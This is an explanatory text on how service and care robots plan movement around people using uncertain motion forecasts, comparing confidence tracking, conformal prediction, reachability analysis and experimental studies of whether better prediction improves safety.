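A robot has to choose its movements using forecasts that will sometimes be wrong. Suppose the care robot expects the resident to walk from the counter to the table, and plans a route on the window side. It could rely less on the forecast if her steps stop matching it (confidence tracking). It could keep a margin around her predicted position, based on how far off earlier forecasts were (conformal prediction). Or it could ignore the forecast and stay out of anywhere she could reach (worst-case reachability). These methods differ in what they guarantee, what they assume about people and how much they slow the robot down.

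### Trusting a model less when it fits badly

Engineers who use inverse planning often choose a fixed value for the rationality coefficient β. Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, had the robot re-estimate β every time it observed the person move. They treat β as the robot's confidence in its model of the person rather than as a measure of her rationality, because when β is low, she may be avoiding something the robot can't see or going somewhere it hasn't considered.

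The robot keeps a probability for each of about ten values of β. After each movement, it updates them with Bayes' rule:

new b(β) ∝ P(u | x, β) × old b(β),

where b(β) is the probability of that value, x is the person's position, u is her latest movement, and P(u | x, β) comes from the choice formula. Between updates, the robot moves the probabilities slightly closer together, so that older movements count for less.

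Suppose β is equally likely to be 0 or 2. At β = 0 the resident moves at random, and at β = 2 she picks the better of two moves 88% of the time. The robot then predicts a 69% chance that her next step will be the better one for reaching the table. If she takes two steps the other way, which takes less than a second, the probability of β = 0 rises to 95% and the forecast falls to 52%, barely better than chance.

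To plan a route, the robot repeats this forecast step by step, which gives the probability of each position she might occupy at each future moment. A high β concentrates the probability along her expected route, while a low β spreads it in all directions. The planner rejects any point on the robot's route where the chance of a collision exceeds 1%. Because wind, for example, can push the robot off its route, the planner treats the robot as if it filled the whole area it might occupy.

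The 1% limit applies to each moment separately. If a route has ten moments with a 1% risk each, the chance of a collision somewhere along it could be anything from 1% to 10%, but the planner counts it as 1%. Fisac and colleagues acknowledge that this estimate is optimistic, but argue that the robot can replan as the danger becomes clearer. That works only if the robot can still get out of the way, but their small quadcopter moved at no more than 0.25 m/s in each direction, a quarter of the walking speed they assumed.

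The researchers recorded 48 walks by 16 people and replayed them around a simulated quadcopter. In some walks, people avoided a coffee spill that was missing from the robot's model. In others, they visited two goals on the robot's list and then returned to their starting point, which wasn't on it. The researchers compared the adaptive robot with two whose confidence was fixed, one at a low level (β = 0.05) and one at a high level (β = 10).

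| Situation | Closest distance to the person | Journey time |
|---|---|---|
| Direct walk to a known goal | Similar for all three robots | Similar for all three |
| Unknown spill | Adaptive robot kept farther away than the others | Adaptive robot was faster than both |
| Unknown goal | Similar for all three robots | Adaptive robot was several seconds faster |

Adapting β improved safety around the spill, but when the goal was missing, it improved only speed. The test was also too small to check the 1% limit, since even 48 walks without a collision would be compatible with a true collision rate of 6%.

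Confidence tracking doesn't help when the resident is heading for the unlisted door, because β stays high until they walk past the table. The method also assumes that people don't react to the robot, as is always the case in replayed recordings. Fisac and colleagues note that a robot may still benefit if people do avoid it. But a person can also dodge into the robot's path, as Winfield's two robots dodged into each other's.

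### Basing the margin on past errors

Conformal prediction uses past errors to draw a region that will contain the true outcome with a chosen frequency. Engineers run the forecasting program on recorded encounters that they did not use to train it, measure its error in each, and sort the errors from smallest to largest. The rule for choosing the margin, as given by Binny and Dixit (2025) in *Who Moved My Distribution?*, is to take the error at position

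(K + 1) × (1 − ε), rounded up,

where K is the number of past errors and ε is the failure rate that the engineers will accept.

With 99 errors and a failure rate of 5%, the margin is the 95th smallest error, because 100 × 0.95 = 95. If the next encounter is of the same kind as the other 99, its error is equally likely to rank anywhere from 1st to 100th among all 100 errors, so it has a 95% chance of being no larger than the margin. If the margin is 0.6 m, the robot plans to stay at least 0.6 m from the resident's predicted position.

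This reasoning doesn't depend on how the program makes its forecasts or how good they are. A poor program gets a larger circle than a good one, but either circle contains the person 95% of the time. Better prediction lets the robot pass closer to people without changing the failure rate.

A planner usually needs margins for several future moments at once. The standard forecasting test uses 12. If engineers want the person to stay inside all 12 circles 95% of the time, they can divide the allowed 5% failure rate equally, which leaves about 0.42% for each moment. The rule then needs at least 239 past cases to give finite margins, and with exactly 239, each margin is the largest error recorded for that moment.

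Engineers can avoid this by recording only the largest error in each encounter. That leaves one number per encounter, so the original 99 cases are enough again. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2025) does this. The drawback of this approach is that the margin is as wide for the next half second as for five seconds ahead, although forecasts are usually much better over the shorter time. *When Environments Shift* (Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) divides each error by a scale chosen for that moment before comparing the errors, which allows the circles to grow with time.

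### What the percentage refers to

The 95% is an average over encounters like those in the recordings. As with a robot's average calibration, the figure can be right overall but badly wrong in one place, such as beside the kitchen table.

The guaranteed rate is also an average over the sets of recordings the engineers might have collected. With 99 cases, about one set in 20 would by chance produce a margin that holds less than 91% of the time. Binny and Dixit use a stricter version of the rule that allows for an unlucky set. Collecting more data also reduces the problem.

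Very low failure rates require a great deal of data. To set a margin that fails once in a million encounters, the rule needs at least 999,999 past cases, and with that many, the margin would equal the largest error among them.

Even a figure of 99% can mean very different things, depending on what it counts:

| What holds 99% of the time | What it still allows |
|---|---|
| The margin, across whole encounters | 10 failures a day in 1,000 encounters |
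| The margin, at each tenth of a second | At least one failure in 55% of eight-second encounters, if failures are independent |
| The margin, on average over a long period | Continuous failure for seven minutes of every 12-hour day, perhaps during lunch |

A margin can fail without a collision. The resident may leave her circle on the side away from the robot, or by only a centimetre, which counts the same as a metre under the guarantee.

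The safety results of Rahaman and colleagues and of Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues also depend on the planner finding a route that avoids the circles. If the resident walks up to a robot in a corner, every available move may lie inside her circle, and in that case the guarantee covers none of them.

### Limiting the size of errors

Conformal risk control extends the method by limiting the average of a chosen penalty, so that large errors can count for more than small ones. Gonzales, Mizuta and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Probabilistic Planning for Human-Robot Interaction using Conformal Risk Control*, apply it to a rule about how fast a robot may approach someone. With a required gap of 1 m, and leaving out a small allowance for the time between updates, the rule is

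B = (rate of change of h) + h ≥ 0, where h = d² − 1

and d is the distance between robot and person in metres. At 2 m, the gap may close at up to 0.75 m/s. At 1.2 m, the limit is 0.18 m/s.

The robot can't calculate B exactly because it depends on what the person does next. It therefore uses a predicted value and requires that to be at least λ, a safety margin, instead of zero. At 2 m, setting λ to 1 reduces the permitted closing speed from 0.75 to 0.5 m/s. The penalty for each past case is the amount by which the error in B exceeded λ, or zero if it didn't. In simplified form, the method picks the smallest λ for which

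(sum of the n past penalties + largest possible penalty) / (n + 1) ≤ α.

Gonzales and colleagues set α to 0.01. A low average penalty can still include rare, large penalties, so their proof needs another step. If the average is at most 0.01, a penalty above 1 can occur at most 1% of the time. A 99% guarantee therefore requires adding another 1 to λ, which lowers the permitted closing speed at 2 m by a further 0.25 m/s.

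They calculated suitable margins in advance, then trained a neural network to choose λ based on the current situation. They tested it in simulated crowds whose movements came from a model trained on recordings of pedestrians, with 500 runs for each method.

| Method | Runs with a collision | Runs that reached the goal |
|---|---|---|
| No margin for uncertainty | 38.8% | 96.4% |
| Fixed margin | 10.2% | 31.6% |
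| Margin adjusted to the situation | 3.0% | 84.8% |

The adjusted margin was both safer and more useful than the fixed one. But Gonzales and colleagues report that the robot fell just short of its 99% target, which they attribute to errors in the network's margin estimates. The mathematical guarantee covers margins calculated by the conformal rule, so it doesn't strictly apply to margins estimated by a network.

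The target also applied separately to each step of a tenth of a second. If a robot met it exactly and its failures were independent, it would get through an eight-second encounter without a violation only 45% of the time. In practice, failures probably cluster, so more encounters would have no violations, but those that had any would tend to have more of them.

### Recalibrating when people react

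Using a conformal margin can start the feedback loop in which a robot's behavior makes its own data out of date. When the robot gives people more room, they move differently, so the prediction errors used to set the margin are no longer representative of the new encounters.

Binny and Dixit's solution is to run the robot with its current margin, collect new encounters, calculate a new margin and adjust the current one most of the way towards it, then repeat until the margin stops changing. They tested this with three simulated vehicles that all kept conformal margins around each other. They aimed for vehicles to be outside their predicted regions no more than 10% of the time.

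| Calibration | Positions outside the region | Runs with a collision |
|---|---|---|
| No margin | Not applicable | 35.2% |
| Once | 40.4% | 2.3% |
| Repeated | 11.0% | 1.0% |
| Repeated, with the forecasting program retrained each time | 7.1% | 0% |

Calibrating once led to a failure rate four times the target, yet it prevented most of the collisions. A safety margin can therefore be useful even when its stated failure rate is wrong. Calibrating once can also be too cautious. In a test with two vehicles and a 15% target, it failed only 0.3% of the time, but its wide margins led to deadlocks.

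Repeated calibration settles only if each change in the margin causes a smaller change in the next one. Suppose widening the margin by 10 cm changes people's behaviour so that the next calibration adds 5 cm, the one after that adds 2.5 cm, and so on. The total increase approaches 20 cm. Binny and Dixit found that when they kept running the version without retraining, its margins began to change again. Their vehicles followed programmed rules, so the tests don't show whether repeated calibration would settle among people, who learn from experience.

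Another problem is what happens in the meantime, because the robot collects its new data while using a margin that may be too small. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues start with a very wide margin and add an allowance each time the robot's behaviour changes:

new margin = q + s × Δ,

where q is the margin calculated from the latest data, Δ is the largest change in the robot's commands, and s is an upper limit on how far people's paths shift in response. Suppose q is 0.6 m, the robot's speed changes by 0.2 m/s, and people's paths shift by at most 0.5 m for each 1 m/s. The new margin is then 0.7 m.

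In a simulation of a car and a pedestrian, this method met its target of keeping 90% of pedestrian paths inside the region throughout, while the margin shrank to about 0.78 m. With one-off calibration, the margin was about 0.54 m and the share of paths that stayed inside fell to nearly zero. Recalibrating without the allowance did just as badly at first, then recovered.

The weak point is s, because the method assumes that a small change in the robot's movement causes a correspondingly small change in the person's. That suits a simulated pedestrian who moves smoothly away from a car, but real pedestrians also make all-or-nothing decisions. Someone might wait for a car doing 30 km/h but step out in front of one doing 28. That difference of 2 km/h changes her position by several metres, and a value of s large enough to account for this would make the margin too wide for most streets.

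### Recalibrating when the setting changes

People's behaviour can also change for reasons other than their reaction to the robot. A care home may be busier at mealtimes, or the robot may move from a ward to a lobby. Rahaman and colleagues address changes linked to something the robot can measure, such as traffic density. They train a program to generate the forecasting errors typical of each value of that measurement. The robot then takes the measurement, generates several hundred artificial errors and calculates a conformal margin from them. It adds an allowance for differences between artificial and real errors.

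The test used a simulated vehicle in a two-lane corridor, and the measurement was the sideways speed of two other agents. In all ten altered settings, including five the program had not encountered in training, the versions with the extra allowance met their 90% target and avoided nearly all collisions. Using one fixed set of recordings often failed when the vehicle planned its route only once. Frequent replanning prevented many of the resulting collisions, even though the margins were still wrong.

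Generating the artificial errors lengthened the calculation from 42 milliseconds per step for planning alone to as much as half a second, in which a person can walk 0.8 m. The method also depends on measuring something that changes when people's behavior does. If a nursing home admits residents who often stop without warning, their sideways speed may not change at all. Rahaman and colleagues leave people's reactions to the robot for future work.

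Adaptive conformal prediction makes no attempt to identify what has changed. It adjusts the margin q after every forecast:

new q = old q + g × (miss − ε),

where miss is 1 if the person left the region and 0 if she didn't, and g sets the speed of adjustment. With ε at 10% and g at 10 cm, each miss widens the margin by 9 cm and each success narrows it by 1 cm. These balance when one forecast in ten fails. The drawback is that the margin grows only after a miss, by which time someone may already be in the robot's path.

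Li, Guo and Li (2026), in *Risk-Sensitive Crowd Navigation with Adaptive Ellipsoidal Conformal Prediction*, measured how well this works in unfamiliar crowds. They replaced circles with ellipses because forecasts tend to be more wrong in some directions than in others. In simulations with 20 pedestrians, the ellipses took up 60% less area than circles and contained people's true positions more often. In the two unfamiliar crowds where the researchers measured it, the ellipses contained those positions 79% to 88% of the time on average, below the 90% target. They had capped the size of the regions, which removed the formal guarantee.

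| Simulated crowd | Runs with a collision |
|---|---|
| Similar to training | 2.2% |
| People merging into the robot's route | 13.3% |
| People crossing the robot's route quickly | 21.4% |
| People speeding up partway through | 24.3% |

In the unfamiliar crowds, these rates were 5 to 7 percentage points lower than the best earlier method's, but still six to eleven times the rate in familiar crowds. Adaptation therefore reduces the harm from distribution shift but is far from removing it.

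Uncapped margins can also keep a robot from reaching its goal in time. *CoCoNav* (Guo, Ni and colleagues, 2026) tested an earlier adaptive planner that treated its margins as strict limits. In one simulated crowd of eight people, that planner took 102 seconds on average and never reached its goal in time. The paper's own system took 39 seconds. It first plans an efficient route, treating entry into a margin as undesirable but allowed, then checks the route strictly. If the route fails the check, the system tries slowing, holding still and several ways of braking. If none of these passes, it brakes anyway and records that it had no certified option.

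CoCoNav collided at most once in ten runs in each of nine simulated settings. But even ten runs without a collision are consistent with a true collision rate of 26%. Guo and colleagues also ran the system on a four-legged robot but reported no figures for those runs.

Their guarantee is unusually open about its exceptions. Over a long period, the share of steps on which the robot comes too close to someone is at most

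ε + r + (share of steps with an untracked person or no certified option).

The term r shrinks very slowly as the robot gains experience. With its tuning constant set to 1, r is still about 11 percentage points after a million steps. The last term has no upper limit. A robot whose camera misses people in wheelchairs could satisfy this formula while repeatedly driving too close to them.

### Keeping out of everywhere a person could reach

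A planner using worst-case reachability calculates every position a person could reach by a given time and keeps the robot out of all of them, without using probabilities. If the person can move in any direction at any speed up to v, the region after t seconds is a circle of radius v × t and area π × (v × t)². The following figures assume a brisk walk of 1.6 m/s.

| Time ahead | Farthest she could get | Area she could be in |
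|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | 0.8 m | 2 m² |
| 1 s | 1.6 m | 8 m² |
| 2 s | 3.2 m | 32 m² |
| 4 s | 6.4 m | 129 m² |

Doubling the time ahead that a robot plans for quadruples the area a person could reach. The space in Fisac and colleagues' example was 3.66 m square. A person walking from the middle at the assumed speed of 1 m/s could reach any corner within 2.6 seconds, while the quadcopter could travel only 0.65 m along the wall in that time. After 2.6 seconds, a planner that had to avoid everywhere the person might be would have nowhere to put the robot. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues call planning against every permissible path "overly conservative".

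Engineers can shrink the region by allowing for momentum. If the resident is walking at 1.6 m/s and can change her velocity by at most 3 m/s each second, then after half a second she must be within 0.375 m of the point 0.8 m straight ahead of where she started. That region covers less than 0.44 m² instead of 2 m². The advantage fades over the next second or two because she has time to turn round.

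Another way to make the method practical is to predict the resident's movements only for the time the robot needs to stop. The care robot doesn't have to avoid everywhere she could be in four seconds, as long as it continually checks that it can stop before she reaches it. Speed and separation monitoring is already a simple form of this, since the largest part of the protective separation distance is the 0.64 m she can cover while the robot reacts and stops.

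This guarantee means that the moving robot can't hit anyone, whatever they want or believe, as long as nobody exceeds the assumed speed and the sensors detect everyone. Like speed and separation monitoring, it fails if someone runs or steps out from behind a corner.

Engineers can be more confident about worst-case limits for a machine than for a person. Fisac and colleagues had a model of the quadcopter's motors and could assume a limit on the wind, so they used reachability analysis to calculate how far it could stray from its planned route, and used probabilities only for the person's movements.

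### What each method offers a care robot

| Method | What it guarantees | What it assumes about people | Cost in speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence tracking | The estimated risk of collision stays below a limit at each moment | They don't react to the robot, and they move oddly when the model is wrong | Mostly detours around people the model explains badly |
| Conformal prediction, calibrated once | The person stays inside the region in a chosen share of encounters | They behave as in the recordings | A wider berth around everyone, set by the larger past errors |
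| Conformal prediction with an allowance for reactions | The same share after each change in the robot's behaviour | Their reactions stay within a known limit | Very wide margins at first |
| Adaptive conformal prediction | The chosen share on average over a long period | Nothing about how they will behave, but the robot must track them | Margins may grow until the robot makes no progress |
| Worst-case reachability | The moving robot never touches anyone | They don't exceed a top speed, and the robot detects them | So high beyond a second or two that few routes remain |

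The evidence for the four methods that use forecasts comes almost entirely from simulations or replayed recordings of people walking. It shows that allowing for uncertainty prevents many of the collisions that happen when a robot trusts a forecast completely, but not that a robot will achieve its stated percentage among people who can react to it.

A care robot could combine these methods, because they work best over different timescales. A stopping system based on reachability would ignore the forecasts and control the robot in the last half second before a possible collision. Conformal margins would help the robot choose a route several seconds ahead, by which time the resident could be anywhere in the kitchen. Confidence tracking could make the robot leave more room than usual around someone whose movements its model predicts poorly.

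With this arrangement, a failed forecast margin usually delays the robot. If a 95% margin fails in 50 of the day's 1,000 encounters, the stopping system may have to intervene up to 50 times. A 99% margin would reduce this to 10, but the robot would have to keep farther from everyone. Engineers can choose between the two margins by comparing the time lost to detours, the time lost to stops and the amount of tea spilled under each.

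## Experiments on whether better prediction makes a robot safer

A few teams have tested the same robot with different forecasting programs as it moved among real people. If better forecasts make robots safer, the robot should be safest with its most accurate program. The results are mixed, and none of the experiments was large enough to show how often a robot would hurt someone.

### Smaller errors without better results

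*How Human Motion Prediction Quality Shapes Social Robot Navigation Performance*, by Stratton, Singamaneni and colleagues, reports a study of 80 people, half at the University of Michigan and half at LAAS-CNRS, a laboratory in Toulouse. Two participants at a time built towers of coloured blocks at six small tables around the edge of a square 3.5 m across. Their blocks lay on opposite sides, so they kept crossing the middle. A robot drove from table to table, supposedly to check on their progress. A motion-capture system gave the robot everyone's position, which removed most of the errors its own cameras would have made.

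Each pair worked beside five versions of the robot, spending about three and a half minutes with each version. The versions differed only in their forecasts. All used the same controller, which repeatedly compared 2,000 possible routes and favoured those that led towards the next table and stayed out of people's personal space. The table gives the average displacement error (the mean distance between predicted and actual positions) over 4.8 seconds.

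| Forecast | What the robot assumed | Error, Michigan | Error, Toulouse |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing, because it ignored people | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| Static | People stay where they are | 1.44 m | 1.25 m |
| Constant velocity | People keep their speed and direction | 1.15 m | 0.93 m |
| Human Scene Transformer | People move like the pedestrians in its training data | 1.20 m | 1.09 m |
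| CoHAN | People and the robot cooperate to avoid each other | 1.51 m | 0.95 m |

Even the smallest of these errors is more than twice the constant-velocity model's 0.39 m error on the standard outdoor recordings. People building towers stop, turn and reach far more often than people crossing a campus. The transformer, which was trained on outdoor pedestrians, did worse than the constant-velocity model at both sites.

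Stratton and colleagues measured team productivity by averaging how quickly the people and the robot completed their tasks. Teams were less productive when forecasting errors were smaller. The size of the errors had no significant relationship with how uncomfortable people felt or how demanding they found the work, but people moved more smoothly when errors were smaller.

Differences in walking speed could explain some or all of the link between good forecasts and lower productivity. Someone who walks twice as fast finishes sooner but also covers twice the distance in 4.8 seconds, so the same mistake about her direction produces twice the error. The link therefore doesn't show that good forecasts harm teamwork.

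The robot that ignored people had a higher team score than either the transformer or CoHAN, the two versions meant to allow for cooperation. It never slowed down or made a detour for anyone, which raised its team score. Participants found it more uncomfortable to be around than the transformer version, but they also moved most smoothly around it, and one commented that it "seemed more predictable".

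Average error was a poor guide partly because forecasts with the same error can be wrong in different ways. When the researchers grouped forecasts whose errors were within 5 cm of each other, they found large differences in how well the forecasts matched people's speed. Suppose a resident walking at 1.2 m/s will reach the robot's route in two seconds, and the robot needs 2.5 seconds to get across. Forecasts that she walks at 0.8 m/s and 1.6 m/s have the same displacement error. If the robot uses the slower forecast, it predicts that she will arrive in three seconds, so it sets off and is still in the way when she gets there. If it uses the faster one, it predicts that she will arrive in 1.5 seconds and waits.

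The study did not measure injury risk, collisions, closest distances or the force of any contact. The researchers capped the robot's speed at 0.3 m/s, which they had found to be a safe limit for their setup. All the participants were under 40.

An earlier experiment with a faster robot did measure distance. *From Crowd Motion Prediction to Robot Navigation in Crowds* (Poddar, Mavrogiannis and Srinivasa, 2023) compared constant-velocity prediction with Social GAN, the program that generates several possible paths. The robot balanced on a ball, had a preferred speed of 0.8 m/s, and moved in a space of 3.6 m by 4.5 m. In one condition, three people walked naturally between the corners. In another, a single "aggressive" walker went straight ahead without avoiding the robot. In the third, a "distracted" walker crossed the space and quickly turned back.

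| Walkers | Error, constant velocity | Error, Social GAN with 1 guess | Error, Social GAN with 20 guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative | 0.39 m | 0.36 m | 0.26 m |
| Aggressive | 0.33 m | 0.39 m | 0.28 m |
| Distracted | 0.46 m | 0.50 m | 0.35 m |

With 20 guesses, Social GAN was the most accurate in all three conditions, yet the robot's closest distance to people and its travel time did not differ significantly between forecasting methods. Social GAN's advantage may also have been smaller than it looks, because the errors for 20 guesses appear to be those of the best guess alone, which the robot couldn't have picked out in advance. With one guess, Social GAN was less accurate than constant velocity around the aggressive and distracted walkers, who are the people a robot most needs to predict.

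The experiment was too small to rule out a useful benefit, with 20 runs per forecast in the cooperative condition and ten in each of the others. Poddar and colleagues found that runs with smaller errors tended to be safer and faster, but the results were too scattered to support a firm conclusion. They suggest that forecasts need to be much more accurate, because errors close to 1 m were common in a space only a few metres across. They add that Social GAN predicted the robot's movement together with everyone else's, so its forecasts for the people nearby were probably also wrong whenever the controller chose a different move from the one predicted for the robot.

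### Who gets out of the way

A robot and a person may pass at a comfortable distance only because the person moved. Wenzel and Probst (2025), in *Spotting the Unfriendly Robot*, proposed a measure called responsibility to show who avoided the collision. It starts from how close the two would come if both kept their present velocity:

D = |p × v| / |v|,

where p is the position of one relative to the other and v is their relative velocity. The next step turns this distance into a level of conflict:

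conflict = max(0, 1 − D / (r_R + r_H)),

where r_R and r_H are the radii of the robot and the person, treated as circles. The conflict is 1 if they are heading straight for each other and 0 if they will miss. At each moment, the calculation compares the actual conflict with what it would have been if one of them had not just changed velocity. It credits any reduction to the one who changed.

Suppose the care robot and the resident each have a radius of 0.3 m and approach head-on. The resident steers aside so that their centres would pass 0.45 m apart, which reduces the conflict from 1 to 0.25. The robot then turns just enough to reduce the conflict to zero. The resident's responsibility is 75% and the robot's is 25%.

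Wenzel and Probst simulated a robot and a person walking towards each other from 20 m apart. In one run only the person gave way, and in another only the robot did. In both runs they passed 1.18 m apart, and the shortest time to collision was 3.63 seconds. Responsibility was the only measure that clearly showed which of them had given way. The robot even scored better on measures of smooth movement when it ignored the person, because it never had to turn. When neither gave way, they collided. A clearance of 1.18 m is therefore weak evidence that a robot is safe if the person created all of it, because the next person may be distracted.

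In the tower-building study, the robot did more than people to avoid collisions at both sites. Its average responsibility for avoiding them was 0.03 in Michigan and 0.18 in Toulouse, compared with −0.04 and 0.02 for people. A negative value means that they steered towards a collision more than away from one. CoHAN assumes that the robot and the person share this work equally, which may be why it predicted people so badly in Michigan. Its error was 0.56 m larger there than in Toulouse, while the other forecasts' errors differed by 0.22 m or less.

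Stratton and colleagues suspect that the robots' size influenced how people behaved. The Michigan robot weighed 25 kg, and participants often ignored it and reached around it to place a block. The Toulouse robot weighed 227 kg, and people gave way to it more often. They could not separate the effect of size from differences in age and culture between the sites.

The measure may have made people look less cooperative than they were. Probst, Wenzel and Dasi (2025), in *Responsibility and Engagement*, explain that it works best in open spaces, because it treats every change of velocity as a response to the other party. A participant who turned from a table to fetch a block would lose credit if the robot happened to be in that direction. The robot also had to turn towards each new table, but the researchers removed those moments from the data. Probst and colleagues also warn that a low score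 isn't always a fault, since someone whom a robot overtakes has no responsibility for avoiding it.

### Results that favour prediction

Aslam, Derajic and colleagues (2025), in *Model Predictive Control for Crowd Navigation via Learning-Based Trajectory Prediction*, found a clearer benefit. They compared constant-velocity prediction with a small neural network called Social-Implicit on a delivery robot with a top speed of 1 m/s. One to three people walked along set routes that crossed, followed or met the robot's path.

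| People walking | Forecast | Average error | Closest distance | Time to goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Constant velocity | 1.66 m | 0.31 m | 18.8 s |
| 1 | Learned | 0.46 m | 0.50 m | 14.8 s |
| 2 | Constant velocity | 0.75 m | 0.22 m | 19.8 s |
| 2 | Learned | 0.56 m | 0.30 m | 24.8 s |
| 3 | Constant velocity | 0.94 m | 0.19 m | 18.7 s |
| 3 | Learned | 0.56 m | 0.27 m | 21.2 s |

The learned forecast widened safety margins by 37% to 62% according to the paper's detailed results, but by 41% to 75% according to its conclusion. With two or three people nearby, the robot also took 14% to 26% longer to reach its goal, so the wider margins may have come partly from more cautious movement rather than better prediction.

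The experiment had 20 runs, ten with each forecast, so each figure in the table is an average of three or four runs, and one unusual run could change it substantially. The constant-velocity forecast was also surprisingly inaccurate. Its average error was 1.66 m with a single person walking a set route, four times its error on the standard recordings. Noisy estimates of walking speed from the robot's sensors could explain this. If so, smoothing those estimates might have narrowed the gap between the two forecasts without any neural network.

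Jafari, Tsai and Liu (2026), in *Empirical Pedestrian Safety Assessment in a Mobile Robot*, separated the effect of prediction from that of another way of measuring danger. Their robot moved as if people were pushing it away, as in the social force model. In the basic version, the push grew as the distance to the person shrank. In another, it grew as the time to collision shrank, where

time to collision = distance / closing speed.

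They then made a predictive version of each, which forecast both paths two seconds ahead, assuming constant velocity, and used the average push over that time. Ten young men each met the robot head-on 20 times in a corridor 3.2 m wide. The robot's top speed was 2 m/s, faster than a brisk walk.

Using time to collision helped the robot slow down earlier, drive more slowly near the person and keep the time to collision from falling as low as it did with the distance-based versions. This is because, with the paper's settings, the time-based push becomes strong sooner. Suppose the robot travels at 2 m/s towards someone walking at 1.6 m/s, and neither slows down. When they are 9 m apart, both kinds of push are below 2 newtons. At 5.4 m, 1.5 seconds before they would collide, the distance-based push is only 11 newtons, while the time-based push is 148 newtons.

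Adding prediction made little difference to most of the safety measures, and none of the differences in people's ratings was statistically significant. This is weaker evidence against prediction than it may seem, because time to collision is itself a forecast. It assumes that both parties will keep their present velocity, and the predictive versions made the same assumption. The experiment therefore suggests that a simple forecast is valuable but that using the same forecast a second time adds little. It did not test a method that could predict turns.

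The robot used time to collision to steer, and the experiment also used it as one of its measures of safety, which favored the robot. The robot's lower speed near people is more independent evidence. But it nearly stopped just before it reached them, and some participants took this as hesitation and felt less comfortable.

### Robot arms in shared workspaces

Trials with robot arms show benefits from adapting the robot's movements to people, but they provide little evidence on whether more accurate forecasts help. Lasota and Shah (2015), in *Analyzing the Effects of Human-Aware Motion Planning on Close-Proximity Human-Robot Collaboration*, had people do a task with an arm that adapted its movements to them and with one that always took the shortest path. With the adaptive arm, people finished 5.57% faster, the gap between person and robot was 15.1% larger, and they felt safer. The study did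 not compare good forecasts with poor ones.

An arm can achieve something similar by reacting quickly. *SplatCtrl* (2026) describes a pilot study in which eight people shared a workspace with an arm that either continually steered around them or stopped whenever someone entered. The arm finished sooner when it steered around people. It also kept a larger average distance from them, because the stopping arm often halted close to the person and stayed there.

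This shows that distance can be a misleading measure of safety. An arm moving quickly 60 cm from a person is more likely to hit them than one that has stopped 30 cm away. A better measure would be how often the gap between robot and person was smaller than the protective separation distance for the robot's speed at that moment.

Most work on more accurate forecasts of human motion for robot arms has not included trials with people. In *Uncertainty Aware-Predictive Control Barrier Functions* (2025), a controller that allowed for uncertainty in its forecasts outperformed one with simpler forecasts and one with none, but the arm was avoiding a model of a human hand. *Human Motion Prediction for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2026) compares three forecasting methods and reports collision-free movement in preliminary simulations, but the system had not yet been tested on a physical arm.

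### Why the results differ

The four experiments with mobile robots differed in almost every respect that could affect the value of a forecast.

| Study | Robot's speed | People and space | Effect of the better forecast on safety measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poddar and colleagues | About 0.8 m/s | One or three people, 3.6 m by 4.5 m | No significant change in closest distance |
| Aslam and colleagues | Up to 1 m/s | One to three people on set routes | Closest distance 37% to 62% larger |
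| Stratton and colleagues | Up to 0.3 m/s | Two people at work, 3.5 m square | Not measured |
| Jafari and colleagues | Up to 2 m/s | One person in a long corridor | Little change |

Prediction helps a slow robot less. A correct forecast that someone will stand still would shorten the care robot's protective separation distance by 31 cm at 0.3 m/s, compared with 64 cm at 1 m/s.

Better prediction can help less when a space is very crowded or nearly empty. In a small space with several people, every route passes close to somebody, so the robot may have no better option even when its forecast is right. In a long corridor with one person walking straight, the constant-velocity model is already close to correct. Better forecasts should matter most where people often turn or stop but the robot still has room to go another way.

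The planner also has to be able to use a more accurate forecast. Poddar and colleagues' controller chose among ten straight-line moves, 36° apart, so a forecast that is 10 cm more accurate will often lead to the same choice. Aslam and colleagues' controller had to keep a minimum distance from each predicted position, so a change in the forecast affected the robot's route more directly. Accurate forecasts can also take longer to compute. In the tower-building study, the robot updated its plan 50 times a second with the simplest forecasts but eight times a second with CoHAN. A person walking at 1.6 m/s covers 3 cm between updates at the faster rate and 20 cm at the slower one.

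Even the closest distance between a robot and a person depends partly on what the person does. *Assessing pedestrian responses to autonomous and personal mobility robots* found that people in public spaces left a robot more room when it moved faster and less room in dense crowds. A fast robot could therefore record larger distances than a slow one because it frightens people away.

Testing with simulated people instead of real ones can change which predictor is more accurate. In Poddar and colleagues' initial simulations, constant velocity was more accurate than Social GAN because the simulated walkers mostly moved in straight lines. With real people, Social GAN with 20 guesses was more accurate. In Winfield's corridor experiment, where prediction sharply reduced intrusions, the proxy humans ran the same program that the robot used to predict them.

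### How large a test of safety has to be

Testing safety itself means counting harm, and harm is rare. Suppose the chance that an encounter harms someone is p, and encounters are independent. The chance of seeing no harm in n encounters is (1 − p)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that the true rate is below p, a tester needs enough harmless encounters to bring this chance down to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3 / p.

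For a rate of 1 in 1,000, this comes to about 3,000 encounters. The number rises to about 4,700 if one person is harmed during the test, and to about 6,300 if two are.

| Encounters without harm | Highest rate of harm still plausible, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 200 | 1.5% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Jafari and colleagues ran 50 trials with each version of their robot. Even if nobody was harmed in any trial, a version that hurts someone in one trial in 20 on average could have had the same result.

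The calculation also assumes that encounters are independent, which they aren't if the same people meet the robot repeatedly. Suppose 30 people have 100 encounters each, and the outcomes for any one person have a correlation of 0.05. The 3,000 encounters then provide as much evidence as about 500 independent ones, since 3,000 / (1 + 99 × 0.05) ≈ 504. This raises the highest plausible rate of harm from 0.1% to 0.6%. Recruiting more people would help more than running longer sessions.

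Showing that better prediction makes a robot safer is harder still, because it requires a comparison. If a robot harms someone in 1 in 1,000 encounters with one prediction method and 1 in 2,000 with a better one, researchers would need about 47,000 encounters with each method to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At 1,000 close encounters a day, one robot would need 47 days to test each method, and dozens of people would be hurt.

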